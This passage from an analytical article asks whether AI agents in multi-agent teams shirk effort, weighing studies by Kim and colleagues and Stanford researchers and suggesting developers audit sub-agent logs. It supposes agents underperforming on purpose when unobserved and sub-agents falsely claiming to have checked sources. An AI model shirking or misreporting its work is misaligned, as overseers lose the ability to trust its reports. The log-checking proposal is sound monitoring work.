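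If the teams did use more tokens, their losses didn't come from doing less in total. An agent could still have written many messages while doing little research, and the averages don't separate messages from research. Each agent in a team was also allowed fewer turns than an agent working alone, so one that stopped early may have run out of turns.

The statistical evidence for coordination overhead is weaker than the evidence from the traces. Kim and colleagues measured overhead once for each team structure and applied the same values to every benchmark, so their regression can't separate overhead from anything else that differs between structures, including effort. A model that used only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, compared with 37.3% for the full model, which also included the coordination measures and several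 other terms.

Kim and colleagues also find that adding more agents tends to stop improving results once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because little room for improvement remains to offset the overhead of coordination. A theory of free-riding could predict a similar pattern. When any one agent can often succeed alone, each member's effort is less likely to determine whether the team succeeds, so each has less reason to work.

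Researchers at Stanford compared single agents with teams more directly by giving both the same amount of computing. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, they tested four models and five ways of organising a team on two sets of multi-step reasoning problems. The single agent almost always matched or outperformed the teams, and used fewer resources. The researchers attribute this to the risk of losing information at each handoff, whereas a single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning.

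Teams did better when the researchers had heavily corrupted the input text, apparently because dividing the work helped to filter out the noise. Lost information and filtered noise explain both results without any change in effort. Agents may still have shirked, since the corrupted text could also have made each agent's contribution more important, but shirking isn't needed to explain the results.

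Telling sub-agents that the orchestrator will read their logs could separate the two explanations. The notice should reduce shirking if sub-agents respond to being observed, but it can't restore a fact that a summary left out. Kim and colleagues kept their prompts identical across conditions, so their results can't show whether such a notice would help.

### What developers could learn from their own logs

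Companies that run multi-agent products can look for missing work by comparing what a sub-agent reports with what its log contains. If an agent claims to have checked a figure against a second source, the log should contain a call that opened that source. Checking this is much easier than judging whether the agent tried hard enough, and a developer could do it for thousands of runs without knowing the correct answers. Published measures usually assess something else. Wu and colleagues note that most model cards, the documents that accompany a new model, describe what the model can do by itself, while newer multi-agent benchmarks score the whole team.

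A rate of false claims or early stops would still need a baseline. Agents in larger teams might stop early more often just because orchestrators tend to give those teams harder questions. Anthropic's guidelines, for example, call for one agent to find a simple fact and several to make a comparison. A developer could control for difficulty by rerunning each of a set of assignments from the logs with the same materials, once in a team and once with a single agent working alone.
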